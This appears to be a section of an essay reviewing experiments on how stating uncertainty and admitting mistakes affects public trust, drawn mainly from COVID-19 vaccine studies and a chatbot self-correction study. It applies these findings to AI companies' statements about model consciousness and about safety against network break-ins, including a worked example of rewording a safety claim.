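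The cautious representative was wrong too, since 40 per cent is outside the range of 50 to 70. People may have been more forgiving because the representative had admitted the limits of the data. The cautious version combined a range, an explanation and a less confident tone, so it is hard to tell which of these helped. The bad news came from researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when officials correct themselves.

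Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns came closer to testing that in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in the UK a similar scenario, in which the manufacturer made the first estimate. Some people read only that the vaccine was 90 per cent effective. Others also read that the true figure was very likely between 83 and 97 per cent, with or without an explanation of why nobody could be exact. The manufacturer later revised the figure to 83 per cent. A parallel version concerned serious side effects, with an estimate of 2 in 10,000, a range of 1 to 6, and a revised figure of 6.

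Adding a range did not at first make people less willing to have the vaccine. After the revision, people who had seen the range for effectiveness were 0.28 points more willing, on a scale from 0 to 6, than those who had seen only the 90 per cent figure. The benefit was similar for side effects (0.21 points) but not quite distinguishable from zero, and explaining the uncertainty added little.

The range seems to have worked by making the bad news less surprising. Of the people who had seen only the 90 per cent figure, 80 per cent said the vaccine had turned out a little less effective than they expected, compared with 59 per cent of those who had also seen the range.

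In both experiments, participants got the bad news in the same sitting, when they could still remember the range. In both, the original estimate turned out to be too hopeful. People might react differently to the opposite correction, where an official had overstated the danger of an AI system.

Many claims about AI are more like forecasts of rare disasters. Batteux and colleagues describe a study in which people read forecasts of a terrorist attack and then learned that it had happened. Participants considered forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. But in a similar study of geological forecasts, there was no evidence that expressing uncertainty made a difference.

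### Numbers, vague words and drawbacks

Numbers seem safer than words for expressing uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one in the field. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues' summary, describing uncertainty in words reduced trust in both the figures and their source, but giving a numerical range did not. Vague wording also did badly in an earlier vaccine experiment described by Batteux and colleagues, in which the announcement said "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be".

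According to the reviews that Stedtnitz and colleagues cite, people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and often don't mind it when it comes from limited data. This is a problem for statements about AI sentience or the loss of human control, because researchers disagree about both. A laboratory reporting how often its model failed a test is much more like the vaccine manufacturer.

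Openness about drawbacks can increase trust while reducing compliance. Petersen and colleagues (2021) found this in experiments on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. However, Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that vague reassurance reduced willingness to be vaccinated almost as much as describing the vaccine's drawbacks did. So officials who avoid mentioning drawbacks may lose trust and gain very little compliance.

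Sceptics may also find balanced information more trustworthy. In April 2021, researchers showed 2,928 UK adults different messages about COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website, and another set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

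*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people hesitant about the vaccines, provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61 per cent felt that key information had been missing. However, respondents may have criticised officials to justify their own attitudes.

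### When hedging can do harm

Uncertainty can make people anxious and reluctant to decide, a reaction psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe it as a risk of being open about what scientists don't know. The risk is most serious when people need to act quickly.

In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Kreps and Kriner's *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) found that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could reduce trust in science in some contexts. Playing down the uncertainty could increase support for science-based policies in the short term. Alarming language increased support for using models to guide policy by 21 per cent, mainly among people who knew less about science, according to Lab News'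 *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*. But when projections changed, the gain in support could shrink and trust in science could fall.

The evidence on how stating uncertainty affects people's actions is mixed. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite one experiment in which people were less willing to act on climate change when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range, and another in which people who were told the uncertainty in a weather forecast took more precautions when they needed to and fewer when they didn't.

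Whether hedging is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the statement is to change. Let c be the immediate loss in the share of people who follow the advice, b the extra share who would keep following it after a change because officials had hedged, and q the chance of a change. Judged only by compliance, hedging is worthwhile when

q × b > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hedging the first statement lowers compliance by 2 percentage points now but would prevent a 10-point loss if the statement later changes. Hedging is then worthwhile if the chance of a change is above 20 per cent. In an evacuation, compliance in the first hour may matter far more than anything later, so the later benefit of hedging is close to zero and a plain instruction is better. Most official claims about AI remain in use for months or years, which makes hedging more attractive. This calculation leaves out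 honesty, which is a reason to state uncertainty even when doing so lowers compliance somewhat.

Political opponents can also exploit an admission of uncertainty. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of COVID-19 science reduced trust more when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans. Americans may have expected Republicans to criticise the models and so taken more notice when Democrats did. In PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* (2020), Kreps advises scientists to present models as "simplifications of reality" and as a best estimate, rather than hide the uncertainty.

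An official body can also overstate uncertainty. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports an experiment led by the psychologist Robert Böhm. It assigned 2,989 American adults to read the CDC web page's old statement that there is no link between vaccines and autism, its new statement that studies have not ruled out a link, or neither. Those who read the new statement thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever people's politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

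This is consistent with the experiments on new vaccines, where the uncertainty was real. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers recommend that health authorities test new messages before publishing them, where possible. AI companies and safety institutes could do the same.

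### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

Even a carefully worded statement can turn out to be wrong, and its source must then decide whether to admit it. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) found that the public saw scientists as more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and said they intended to do better. But Stedtnitz and colleagues, citing Freitag and colleagues (2023), write that people who have to admit they were wrong lose some of their reputation.

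Admitting a mistake can lower or raise trust in an agency, depending on the comparison. An agency that admits a mistake may be trusted less than one that never made it, but more than one that waited for a journalist to expose it.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested part of this with 120 people who chatted with a chatbot called Drew about everyday subjects such as food. During the conversation, Drew falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Either Drew, a web page, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim. Participants rated their belief and Drew's credibility from 1 to 7.

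| Who made the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, but people thought better of Drew when it made the correction itself. Several said that this showed honesty. Drew may still have lost some trust by correcting itself, though less than when someone else corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to the chatbot's credibility, but their experiment can't establish this because nobody used a version of Drew that made no mistake, and they measured credibility only at the end.

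The mistakes were also minor, and Drew made only one. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, but showing that the system had improved worked better. A company that has wrongly called its model safe may therefore need to show what it has changed as well as apologise.

Admitting mistakes might also make a chatbot seem more human. One participant said that small errors made Drew "feel more real". If that reaction is common, a chatbot that corrects a false belief about spinach could also make people slightly more likely to believe it has a mind.

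### Proposals for statements about AI consciousness

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose that organisations acknowledge the uncertainty in their work and avoid overconfident claims about their ability to understand or create conscious AI. They worry that confused ideas could become entrenched in public opinion and take decades to clear up.

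This applies to denials as well as promises. Butlin and Lappas think it is useful for a company to explain why it believes its current systems are not conscious. But they say a chatbot shouldn't insist that, as an AI, it couldn't possibly be conscious, since many experts think conscious AI is possible. They suggest it could express uncertainty or link to a page of answers to common questions. They also object to companies advertising consciousness as a goal, because this could attract investment and start a race to build a conscious system.

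In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the question "Are you conscious?" with "The short answer? No." In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026), who works at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests what might be a better answer. The chatbot explains that its training makes fluent conversation an unreliable sign of consciousness. It says that most experts think current language models are not conscious, that they disagree about whether an AI ever could be, and that their views may change.

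Another version avoids the word "I", because a chatbot that uses "I" to question whether it has a mind could confuse people. Comșa recommends this version only if the chatbot avoids "I" elsewhere too or explains why its style changes, since a sudden switch could seem odd.

Nobody seems to have tested whether either proposal changes what people believe or prepares them for a later change of position. Comșa cites a 2026 study in which telling people that a chatbot was not conscious made it seem more human, and notes that the effect of an agnostic answer is unknown. The vaccine experiments offer only limited support, because expert disagreement is the kind of uncertainty that people like least. An agnostic answer that left out what most experts think could also exaggerate the doubt about current systems, as the CDC's new page did for vaccines.

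Researchers could test this by adapting Batteux and colleagues' design. One group would read a company's flat denial that its AI is conscious, and another would read an answer like Comșa's. Both groups would then read that the company had changed its position. The researchers would measure trust in the company and belief in AI consciousness before and after the change, and again some weeks later.

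### Rewriting a claim about safety

Suppose a company plans to announce: "Our new model is safe and cannot help criminals break into computer networks." A more careful version, with invented details, might read:

"In 300 attempts, outside testers never got the model to break into a protected test network. We are fairly confident that it would succeed in no more than about 1 per cent of similar attempts, but we know much less about attackers with better tools. We will withdraw this assessment if any tester succeeds, and we will publish new results by 1 March."

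The new version gives the evidence, how confident the company is, and what would change its mind. The 1 per cent figure comes from the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate were p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and lower when p is higher. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate above 1 per cent, but not with one slightly below it. If the testers kept trying the same trick, their attempts were not independent and the evidence is weaker.

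The calculation also shows that the original sentence claimed too much. The tests can't rule out a success rate of 1 per cent, and at that rate a criminal who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The company therefore shouldn't call the model safe on this evidence alone.

If a tester broke in a month later, the company could point out that it had said a break-in would change its assessment. People who had read the original sentence would have more reason to wonder whether the company had lied. This advantage is plausible but untested, since none of the vaccine experiments told people in advance what would change the estimate. The promise would also let outsiders check whether the company kept it.

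Journalists will probably shorten the statement and may drop its qualifications, as the government did when it quoted Burnham's warning. The company could reduce this risk by offering its own headline, such as "Testers fail to make AI model hack protected network in 300 attempts". That headline would still be true if someone succeeded on the next attempt, whereas "AI model is safe" would need a correction.
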